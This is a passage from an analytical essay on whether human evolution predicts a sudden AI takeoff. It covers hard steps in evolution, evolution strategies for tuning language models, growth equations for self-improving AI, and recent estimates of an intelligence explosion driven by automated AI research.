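| The split from chimpanzees | 6 million | 0.5% |
| The split from orangutans | 14 million | 1% |
| Our mouse-like ancestors | 50 million | 4% |
| The common ancestor of humans and octopuses | 560 million | 41% |

Yudkowsky concludes that a hard step between *Australopithecus* and modern humans is implausible, and that even the whole period since our mouse-like ancestors is probably too short for one. He thinks a hard step is more likely to lie between spiders and lizards.

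Shulman and Bostrom conclude, slightly more weakly, that there was at most one hard step since the split from chimpanzees. A single hard step is harder to exclude than two, because observers appear soon after the last hard step and so will always find it in their recent past. Carter's original list of hard steps had only two entries, the genetic code and a "final breakthrough in cerebral development". Such a breakthrough could have been a matter of great luck if animals had been ready for it for hundreds of millions of years and none had made it. If it required a brain like an ape's to start from, it came too soon after such brains appeared to have been so lucky, and the table gives odds of about a hundred to one against that. I find the second account more plausible, since so much of a human brain is already present in a chimpanzee's.

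We can't detect every kind of luck from the timing of evolutionary steps. Shulman and Bostrom describe a scenario in which nervous systems evolve quickly, but most kinds can never develop into anything like a human brain, and whichever kind appears first prevents others from evolving. Observers would evolve only on planets lucky enough to start with the right kind. Evolution on those planets would proceed at a normal pace, so their inhabitants would see nothing unusual in the dates.

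#### Crows and octopuses

Other clever animals provide a different kind of evidence from our own intelligence, because observers will always find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but not necessarily in other lineages. If intelligence evolved repeatedly in separate lineages, luck is a poor explanation.

Shulman and Bostrom take the abilities of octopuses, crows and elephants as evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to fairly advanced learning was not extremely hard. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants,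 whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

They also see two ways the evidence could mislead. All of these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and perhaps other features whose importance nobody has noticed. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that could never be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess without being a step toward general intelligence.

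These animals provide no direct evidence about the gap between crow and human intelligence, because no other living species has crossed it. The timing evidence bears on part of that gap. Together, the two kinds of evidence make an extremely hard step in the evolution of brains unlikely, unless it was in the basic design of the neuron or was a breakthrough that many animals had long been ready to make.

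Even a hard step would matter less for engineers than for evolution. Yudkowsky imagines a step that makes planets with mice rarer by a factor of 10^50. If such a step requires several parts that are useless separately, evolution might need extreme luck to assemble them, while a designer who could see how they fit together might not find it difficult.

#### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills and colleagues question whether we need hard steps to explain Earth's history. Transitions are considered hard mainly because they seem to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues give other reasons why we might see only one example. The first species to make a transition may have filled the niche and kept others from making it later. Or several species may have made the transition, and all but one died out and left no recognizable fossils.

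They illustrate the second possibility with an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Biologists long believed that complex cells had only once gained photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium, more than a billion years ago. *Paulinella* did it separately, about 90 to 140 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that this had happened more than once.

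Mills and colleagues also propose that humans appeared late because Earth became suitable for us only recently, whereas Carter assumed it had been suitable all along. People can't live for long with less than about 53–59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only 400 to 420 million years ago, so humans could have survived for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. Fires need even more oxygen, about 88% of today's level. If each major transition happened fairly predictably once conditions allowed it, we would have appeared late without any improbable luck.

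They do not claim to have disproved the hard-step model, and their alternative also requires that the environmental changes were likely. If they are right, observer selection is less of a problem for the argument from human evolution, because evolution would have produced something like us without a vast number of planets where it failed. But oxygen explains only why humans did not appear in the first 91% of Earth's history. The air had been breathable for about 400 million years before anyone like us evolved, so something else must explain the timing of the last step.

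## How evolution differs from machine learning

Even if luck played little part in human evolution and the last steps to human intelligence were easy to find, we still have to decide which part of AI development corresponds to evolution before we can apply this to machines. Human intelligence came from an *outer loop*, in which natural selection shaped the genes that build a brain, and an *inner loop*, in which each brain learned during its lifetime. AI development also has layers, and people match them to evolution in at least three ways.

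| Comparison | What matches natural selection | What matches a lifetime of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution as a training run | Gradient descent | What the trained network learns while in use |
| Evolution as the researchers' search | People trying out designs | The training run |
| Evolution and lifetime together as pretraining | Part of pretraining | The rest of pretraining |

If evolution is like a training run, a network might become able to learn by itself and then gain abilities far faster than training added them. This jump would happen during a single run or soon after it.

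If researchers play the role of natural selection, the code they write corresponds to the genome. A small change in the code could still produce a much better learner, as small genetic changes may have done in our ancestors. But the jump would come between one model and the next. Its timing would depend on how quickly people find such changes, and human evolution is poor evidence about that.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. The model starts with random connections and ends with knowledge of the world and some ability to learn from whatever it reads next. If pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood combined, the human takeoff most resembles the point when deployed AI systems start to keep what they learn and build on it.

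### Why training is a poor match for evolution

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) argues against comparing evolution to a training run. For the comparison to hold, he says, an automated search would have to find a learner, do most of the work of designing it, and no longer be needed once the learner was running. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is unlikely to come about in a way that meets all three conditions.

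One of his reasons is that engineers rarely copy evolution's method. People who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics, then built and tested machines, rather than breeding thousands of random ones. People also invented all the well-known learning algorithms. Automated search works best for programs that need little computation but are too complicated to write by hand. A program that recognizes trucks in photographs, for example, can run thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer.

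Byrnes expects that an early AGI would need at least weeks or months to learn about the world from scratch, which would make an outer loop very slow. At a month per trial, 250,000 consecutive generations would take about 21,000 years. Developers would complete a few dozen trials, which is enough to adjust the settings of a learning algorithm but not to invent a new one.

Byrnes also expects a learner found by blind search to run slowly. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, so if the learner needed a memory, the search might build one out of multiplications, even though the chip already has a far faster memory.

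Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with code and a lifetime with training, but he allows one exception, a search that produces a system with both a great deal of knowledge and the ability to keep extending it. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, was already a partial example. Byrnes doubted that training could go much further, because a network that can already produce the answer doesn't need to learn it during the task. Language models have since improved greatly through this kind of training, so the exception deserves more weight than he gave it in 2021. It is also the case where pretraining most closely resembles evolution.

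### What genes can store

The size of the genome supports Byrnes's preferred comparison. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion connections between neurons. Identifying one neuron among 16 billion takes about 34 bits, so a complete list of which neurons connect would need about 425 terabytes, more than 500,000 times what the genome holds.

The brain doesn't have to store that much information, though. Byrnes acknowledges in a correction to his essay that connections in a perfectly regular grid would store none. Still, experience must supply most of the detail. Neuroscientists call this limit on what the genome can specify the *genomic bottleneck*.

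A trained network has no such bottleneck. If it has 7 billion parameters and each takes two bytes, everything it learned fits into a 14-gigabyte file that anyone with access can copy exactly. A baby inherits a brain that learns well but has to start learning again, while a new copy of a network starts with everything the original learned.

Because genes could hold so little knowledge, natural selection could make our ancestors much more capable only by improving their bodies, their instincts or the way they learned. AI developers can also improve a system by putting more knowledge directly into it. The system's abilities could then rise steadily for years without any improvement in how it learns, which has no close parallel in human evolution before culture.

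### One score against billions of directions

Natural selection acts on only one score per animal, its number of offspring. Gradient descent on a network with 7 billion parameters uses 7 billion numbers at each step, one for each parameter, and calculating them takes only about three times as much computation as running the network once.

To see how much information a single score leaves out, suppose we want to find the direction of steepest improvement but can only randomly change all *d* parameters and measure how the score changes.

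1. Make *n* random changes and record how much each one raises or lowers the score.
2. Average the changes, weighting each by its effect on the score.
3. A change affects the score in proportion to *u*, the distance it happens to go in the steepest direction. Its weighted contribution in that direction is therefore proportional to *u*², which is never negative. If we choose units in which *u* is typically 1, the average contribution is 1.
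4. In any other direction, the contribution is *u* times an unrelated random number, which is negative as often as positive. The average of *n* such contributions is typically off from zero by 1/√n.
5. There are *d* − 1 other directions. Their errors combine like the sides of a right triangle, for a total of √((d − 1)/n).

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it comes to 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/n), which is about √(n/d) when there are far fewer trials than parameters. For a network with 7 billion parameters:

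| Random trials | Cosine | Angle from the best direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.000065 | 89.996° |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 | 89.93° |
| 1 million | 0.012 | 89.3° |
| 7 billion | 0.71 | 45° |

Natural selection in a sexual species works somewhat like this average, because recombination tests each gene variant in many different bodies. The sideways errors correspond to genetic drift, the random change in how common each variant is. If a population of 10,000 carried 10 million variants, the cosine for one generation would be at most about 0.03. The real figure would be lower, because luck also affects how many offspring an animal has.

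By this cosine measure, gradient descent is far better than natural selection. But the measure counts all sideways movement as wasted, and recent experiments with language models show that much of it can be harmless.

### Tuning language models by random changes

*Evolution strategies* repeat the averaging procedure above. A computer makes randomly altered copies of a network, scores them, and moves the original towards the weighted average of the alterations. It then discards the copies and starts again.

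Few people expected this to work on networks with billions of parameters. But Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used populations of only 30 to tune seven language models that had already been through pretraining. In their main task, Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two common forms of reinforcement learning, which use gradients to make well-rewarded answers more likely. Every method got the same number of practice attempts. These are the percentages of problems that four of the models solved:

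| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO (better of two versions) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

According to Qiu and colleagues, earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) give a maximum of 1,440 for the best-known of those experiments, which is still 48 times as large as a population of 30.

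#### Why so few copies were enough

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with 30 copies of a network with 7 billion parameters, each step moves the network about 15,000 times as far sideways as in the useful direction. The method can still work if the sideways movement does little harm. Using more copies shrinks the sideways part of the step but hardly changes the useful part. In the paper's experiments, the gain per step stopped growing at around 30 copies, because by then the sideways movement was no longer doing much harm.

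*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) measured the sideways movement in a model with 4 billion parameters. A model moving purely at random would travel a distance of α√(dT/N) in T steps, where α is the step size, d the number of parameters and N the number of copies. With a step size of 0.00075 and 30 copies, that distance is about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so almost all of the movement was drift. GRPO reached similar accuracy on the same series of four tasks but moved the model only 1.84.

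Hoy and colleagues also blended the two tuned networks in different proportions, and the blends worked about as well as the originals. But the drift probably did some harm. By the end of the four tasks, the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies, but had risen to 78.3% with GRPO.

A simplified calculation shows how much it helps when many directions don't affect performance. Suppose performance falls off equally steeply in *k* directions and doesn't change in the others. The best step based on *n* random trials then gives about n/(n + k) of the improvement from the best gradient step, so matching one gradient step takes roughly n + k trials in total. If all 7 billion directions matter, that is about 7 billion trials, but if only 300 matter, 30 copies can do it in 11 steps.

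Evidence suggests that few directions in parameter space matter after pretraining. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites work in which researchers successfully tuned models within a small, randomly chosen set of directions. It also cites an experiment in which a model learned a mathematical reasoning task through changes to only 13 parameters.

The averaging matters too. Dailey and colleagues found that for much of a tuning run, every altered copy did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving because differences in how badly the copies did showed which way to move. When the researchers followed only the best copy at each step, the network still improved, but more slowly. Natural selection can't do quite the same thing, because an asexual species doesn't improve if every mutant is worse than its parent. Recombination gets closer to averaging, because it separates a useful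 variant from the harmful ones that came with it.

#### When the penalty returns

Small populations also need informative scores. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that a single pair of opposite changes can be enough if the score is fine-grained. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, many pairs tie and provide no guidance. Some failures also came from rescaling the scores. With only two copies, the usual method turns any difference into +1 and −1, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. Models that had failed to learn recovered when the researchers turned this rescaling off. In evolution, the number of offspring is also a coarse score because it is always a whole number.

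*Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, because nearly every random change is almost at right angles to the useful direction. It instead uses gradients to find a few promising directions and searches only among those. The claim about geometry is correct, but the Countdown results show that direct evolution strategies can still make progress. The warning about drift is better supported, because Hoy and colleagues measured a loss of general knowledge.

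The penalty is far larger when a language model has to learn from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small one entirely by evolution strategies, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of 2 did much worse than the larger ones. The largest population predicted text slightly better than a comparison network trained by a basic form of gradient descent, but used about 180 times as much computing time. Developers normally use better forms of gradient descent. Learning from scratch doesn't always take this much computation, though. Dailey and colleagues trained a network with 60,000 parameters to read handwritten digits, starting from random connections, with only 16 copies of the network.

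These results support part of the argument from human evolution. A crude search can greatly improve a system that is already capable, and natural selection also started with a capable system when it turned an ape's brain into ours. But gradient descent had already produced most of these language models' abilities during pretraining, and tuning may mainly have brought them out. The experiments also do not show that random changes can take a model far beyond what its pretraining prepared it for.

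### Whether AI training wastes what it learns

Pope thinks culture brought such a sudden gain because evolution had been so wasteful. Brains went through billions of steps of learning (the inner loop) for each step of evolution (the outer loop), and what they learned was lost when each generation died. He concludes that AI developers have no reason to repeat this waste.

Developers use small training runs to choose the settings, then put most of their computation into one much larger run and keep the trained network. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 combined took as much computation as the final run. Researchers have built systems with an inner and an outer loop, but he thinks a very lopsided split of computation between the two is inefficient. In one such system,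 the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

Pope concedes that developers discard something by training each new model from scratch, but he argues that each model uses so much more computation than the last that there is little to recover. If each uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). If each uses twice as much, the earlier models together used almost as much as the newest. Either way, perfect reuse could at most double the computation behind the newest model, whereas Pope credits culture with a gain of several orders of magnitude.

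This is a good argument against expecting a jump for the same reason during a training run. It is weaker if pretraining is the better match for evolution, because AI systems also learn while they are in use. A language model may spend hours working out how to fix a program, and unless someone saves the result, the next copy has to work it out again. Keeping and sharing such discoveries might bring far less than a billionfold gain, but even a tenfold increase in the pace of progress would fit ten years' work into one.

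Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible by two routes: AI systems that do AI research, and AI systems that gather their own training data, for example by running biology experiments. He expects a takeoff by either route to be less abrupt than the human one, because neither would suddenly start a process many orders of magnitude faster than everything before it. He also thinks developers can study both routes in existing systems, which would make such a takeoff easier to manage.

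One reply to Pope is that some learning needs no new data from outside. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, became better than any human within days by playing against itself. Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with only pens and paper would learn more mathematics. In 2023, nobody knew how to make language models improve without limit in this way, so a solution might have brought a sudden leap. The counterargument is that this inability was one of many inefficiencies in AI training, and developers would probably reduce it step by step like the others. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of training language models, so some of the gain has already come gradually, over successive models.

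In a long response to Pope, Zvi Mowshowitz did not accept that the human case is irrelevant to AI. Even if culture fully explains the human takeoff, the case still shows that a huge improvement can go unused for a very long time. Pope could answer that natural selection has no foresight, while researchers look for waste and try to remove it. The strength of that answer depends on how reliably developers find simple improvements, which Christiano and Ngo disagree about.

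### Whether evolution sets an upper limit on difficulty

Yudkowsky's claim that progress should be no harder for engineers than it was for natural selection doesn't depend on AI training resembling evolution. But to use the claim as an upper limit, we have to decide how to measure effort.

In a 2020 draft report forecasting when AI would transform the world, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated that the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors and their contemporaries had performed about 10^41 operations. This was the most demanding of the forecast's several biological comparisons. It may still be too low as an upper limit, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which evolution did not have to simulate. It also assumes that evolution was not extremely lucky. If it was, a rerun with the same amount of computation might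 fail.

Engineers also can't afford to run as many trials as evolution did. A population of 10,000 over the 250,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees comes to 2.5 billion lives. Even if it cost only $1,000 to train an AI system as thoroughly as a lifetime trains a brain, that many trials would cost $2.5 trillion. Engineers therefore have to learn much more from each trial.

Gradients give machine learning far more guidance than a count of offspring gives evolution, and engineers can combine parts that would be useless separately. Byrnes adds that early humans had to start a culture before there was much to learn from it, whereas AI developers can give a system a whole culture's writing from the beginning.

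Still, engineers can't always easily do what evolution has done. Bacteria gather raw materials, repair themselves and make complete copies of themselves. Nobody has built a machine that can do all of this on its own, even though we know it's possible. Yudkowsky's limit is more convincing for intelligence, because computers can already do much of what brains do, but it depends on engineers having suitable hardware and good ways to test their designs.

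Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI is hard to build, though people often argue that it is. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, inefficient one would work. Birds are far more complicated than the first aeroplanes, but people could fly soon after they had engines with enough power. Similarly, even if a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain were enough for human-level AI, our brains would look just as they do now, because a brain that used ten times as much energy would need twice what the whole body uses today.

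The number of small genetic changes behind the human brain is therefore not a minimum for engineers, who might reach similar abilities with fewer changes and much more electricity. But Kokotajlo's argument only removes a reason to think AI is hard. It doesn't show that there is a simple design for intelligence, as there was for flight. Even if there is, and engineers need far less effort than evolution did, they might still reach human abilities through a long series of small improvements.

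## From evolutionary returns to forecasts of AI progress

Even if engineers can improve minds more easily than natural selection did, progress could still be slow. Yudkowsky's forecast of rapid progress depends on folding, the idea that an AI improving itself would apply more optimization as it became more capable, which natural selection did not do. The idea predates his debate with Hanson. A 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, contrasted y′ = P(evolution) with y′ = P(y), where y′ is the rate of progress.

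### Folding as a growth equation

Let *I* stand for a system's intelligence and dI/dt for the rate at which it rises. Under steady outside pressure with constant returns, the equation is

dI/dt = c

and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If the system does the improving itself, the equation becomes

dI/dt = cI^r

where r measures how strongly present intelligence speeds up further gains. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and c is 0.1 per year, so that every case begins with growth of 10% a year:

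| r | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as steady outside pressure) | 90 | 990 | 9,990 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 180 | 612 |
| 1 | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| 1.5 | 13.7 | 18 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 9.9 | 9.99 |

When r is below 1, intelligence keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. When r is 1, that rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the rate rises, and the equation gives infinite intelligence after 20 years for r = 1.5 and after 10 years for r = 2. Something would have to stop the real process before then.

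The feedback has to repeat for growth to be exponential. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky describes a man earning $100,000 a year who buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. His income rises once, then stays level. It would grow exponentially only if he kept reinvesting. Likewise, a program that speeds itself up once and finds nothing else to improve has gained very little from working on itself.

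To illustrate strong feedback, Yudkowsky imagines chip engineers who are simulations running on the chips they design. If each doubling of chip speed takes 18 months of their own time, the first takes 18 calendar months, the next nine, and the one after that four and a half, so speed becomes infinite after three years. He did not expect this to happen, but the example shows how feedback can turn exponential progress into something much faster. Historical data on chip speeds cannot distinguish between a doubling every 18 calendar months and a doubling every 18 months of researchers' time, because the two have always been the same.

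In *Hard Takeoff*, from the same month, he concluded that a folded process should either peter out or explode, and that only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would produce a takeoff slow enough for people to follow. The equation doesn't support this. With r = 0.5, the process neither peters out nor explodes, and a tenfold gain takes 43 years. One commenter pointed out that even exponential growth can be fast or slow, depending on the constant. Cutting c to 0.01 would lengthen the 23 years in the table to 230.

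Yudkowsky answered a similar objection by arguing that the timescales people can follow are a narrow band among all possible ones, so most processes will fall outside it. The commenter replied that AI starts inside that band, because humans do the early work and build the parts. Hanson complained that the model left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest economic growth models.

### What the hominid record leaves open

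Knowing the value of r could help to settle the argument, but fossils alone can't determine it, because r depends on two quantities and fossils provide evidence about only one of them. Let *Q* be all the optimization applied so far.

1. Suppose intelligence rises as Q^p. If p is 1, equal amounts of optimization bring equal gains, and if p is less than 1, returns diminish.
2. Suppose a system with intelligence *I* does design work at a rate proportional to I^a. If a is 1, a mind twice as intelligent works twice as fast.
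3. The gain from one more unit of optimization is then proportional to I^(1 − 1/p).
4. Multiplying this by the rate of work gives r = a + 1 − 1/p.

| Returns to optimization | Work rises as √I (a = 0.5) | Work rises as I (a = 1) | Work rises as I² (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing, p = 2/3 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.5 |
| Constant, p = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
| Increasing, p = 1.5 | r = 0.83 | r = 1.33 | r = 2.33 |

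The fossils give a rough idea of p at best, since they can't rule out a gentle decline in returns. They provide no information about a, because no hominid ever redesigned its own brain. Every outcome in the table is therefore compatible with the fossil record. Yudkowsky's 2013 report nevertheless puts hominid history first among his reasons for expecting an intelligence explosion. Earlier, in *Hard Takeoff*, he had called the evidence for a threshold in general intelligence only a light suggestion.

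In the table, r is above 1 exactly when a × p is above 1. This happens when each doubling of all the work done so far more than doubles the rate of further work. Economists can try to measure this relationship directly in AI research, without inferring it from hominid evolution.

### The old expectations in 2026

People who took the evolutionary argument seriously drew a growth curve from it, but they also expected AI to need little extra hardware, to depend mainly on better algorithms, and to pass quickly from just below human ability to beyond it. The evidence since then is mixed.

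The expectation about hardware has held up worst. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky suspected that a well-designed midsize computer cluster could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. Developers got better AI by using vastly more computation. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, which amounts to more than three-million-fold over a decade.

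Training needs so much computation because its returns accumulate slowly. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as computation (C) increases, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05). Ten times the computation cuts the error by 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the computation. Returns to computation diminish steeply when measured by prediction error, but computation is only one input, and a small fall in error can still make a model much more useful.

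The emphasis on algorithms looks much better. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, compared with an earlier estimate of threefold. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best available. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

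The contributions of algorithms and hardware to AI progress are hard to separate, like those of brain size and wiring to human intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old network designs with and without later innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 for improvements that help equally at any scale. Many of the better algorithms were valuable mainly because developers had the hardware to run them at large scale.

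The algorithms also differ from what Yudkowsky had in mind. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* expected a real AI's code to be small and already well optimized, and the mind itself to consist of a vast number of learned connections. Today's neural networks are much closer to this than to a program that rewrites its own reasoning line by line.

AI has moved toward human ability quickly, but over years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of the software and research tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take humans. According to Tadepalli, this length doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting only from 2023. At the faster rate, going from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks takes almost two years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index rose almost twice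 as fast in the latest two years covered as in the two years before.

The clearest candidate for a jump came in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's own scores, estimates that the model gained about eight points in two months, when a gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.7, then returned to the older trend. Opus is a separate line of models, so this does not rule out a jump, but it suggests that Mythos had not sped up Anthropic's research enough to raise its other models above the trend.

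Smooth progress in AI ability can still have sudden effects. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. It sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and had its own models rate how far each was automated, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of those ratings. If the estimate is roughly right, steady gains in ability made Claude capable of leading many tasks within the same few months. A large jump may therefore appear in the work AI does for its developers before it appears in test scores.

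### Estimates from AI research itself

Pope argued in 2023 that evidence about a fast takeoff would have to come from AI development, and the main forecasts now use such evidence. They concern whether AI research could keep accelerating through better software alone, with no new chips or human researchers. Tadepalli calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion.

The usual measure is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This ratio is a × p measured on software instead of brains, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, published two estimates in 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the ratio between 1 and 4. Davidson and Tom Houlden used computer vision data to reach a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers have found 0.83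 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models.

Tadepalli objects that a single number treats enough copies of a weak researcher as equal to one great researcher. No number of first-year students adds up to Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress:

- *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
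- *Efficiency* is how much research AI produces per unit of computation on those tasks.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. The model puts a ceiling on research output, even with unlimited computation:

ceiling = human output / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, the ceiling works out as follows:

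| Share of tasks AI can do | Most research possible, compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 26% | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 5.9 times |
| 90% | about 370 times |

The 26% row matches the share of work that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026, although leading a task under supervision isn't the same as doing it alone. Automating the last few tasks raises the ceiling far more than automating the first few.

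If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computation. Efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers those computers can run, which otherwise stays fixed. An intelligence explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

To estimate efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate, about 2.5-fold a year, by that of research staff at leading companies, about 2.4-fold. On the logarithmic scale these are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07. Capability comes out at 3.45, far above the threshold. Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times:

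| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability improves fast enough, efficiency does not | 37% |
| Efficiency improves fast enough, capability does not | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The 49% depends on input ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, which is poor, so it is not a probability that an explosion will happen. Estimates of efficiency progress run from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The low figure, which counts only improvements that work at any scale, would give a ratio of about 0.1. Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate would give 2.1, but it concerns the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether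 an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

The model also leaves out important factors that could make progress slower or faster. It omits the computation that experiments use, which could slow it. It counts an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a more efficient worker, and it assumes that AI never takes over all the tasks. Still, researchers can measure the model's inputs more accurately next year, which they can't do for the intelligence of *Homo erectus*.

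### How long each round takes

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round the generation time and shows that this time determines whether intelligence can approach infinity at a definite date. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so intelligence stays finite however large the gains.

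In the example of the simulated chip engineers, speed became infinite after three years because each doubling took half as long as the last. If no new generation of chips can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take about 35 months. After that, speed doubles every month, or about 4,000-fold a year, but this growth is exponential, so speed remains finite.

The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, is a physical example from Yudkowsky's 2013 report, though he used it to introduce returns on investment. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction took two minutes to double because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. If immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return on each round would have been the same, but each round would have taken less time.

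Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. A developer might rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving the training process takes months and replacing the machines that make chips takes decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off. Ord warns that even a steady speed-up could be dangerously fast.

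Ord also shows that we can't infer later returns from returns over a limited stretch unless we assume the same formula continues to hold. Growth can be slow at one stage and faster at a later one. This weakens Tadepalli's estimates, which extrapolate from about a decade of data, and weakens the hominid argument even more, because its data stop at the human level.

Some measures could mislead us about whether an explosion had occurred. METR's task length would become infinite if a model perfectly completed every task of the kind METR tests, but the model might still be bad at learning new skills or inventing new ideas.

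### A simple core nobody has found

None of these forecasts allows for a completely different kind of AI. Byrnes, who in 2021 had argued against comparing evolution to a training run, makes the case for one in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and the human brain is his evidence:

1. The instructions for the brain fit into a small genome.
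2. The cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated about 100 million times and starting from random connections.
3. Not much evolution happened between chimpanzees and us.
4. That one design, without modification, went on to invent farming, science and rockets.
5. So there is a learning algorithm, simple enough to discover, that can do all of this, and nobody has found it yet.

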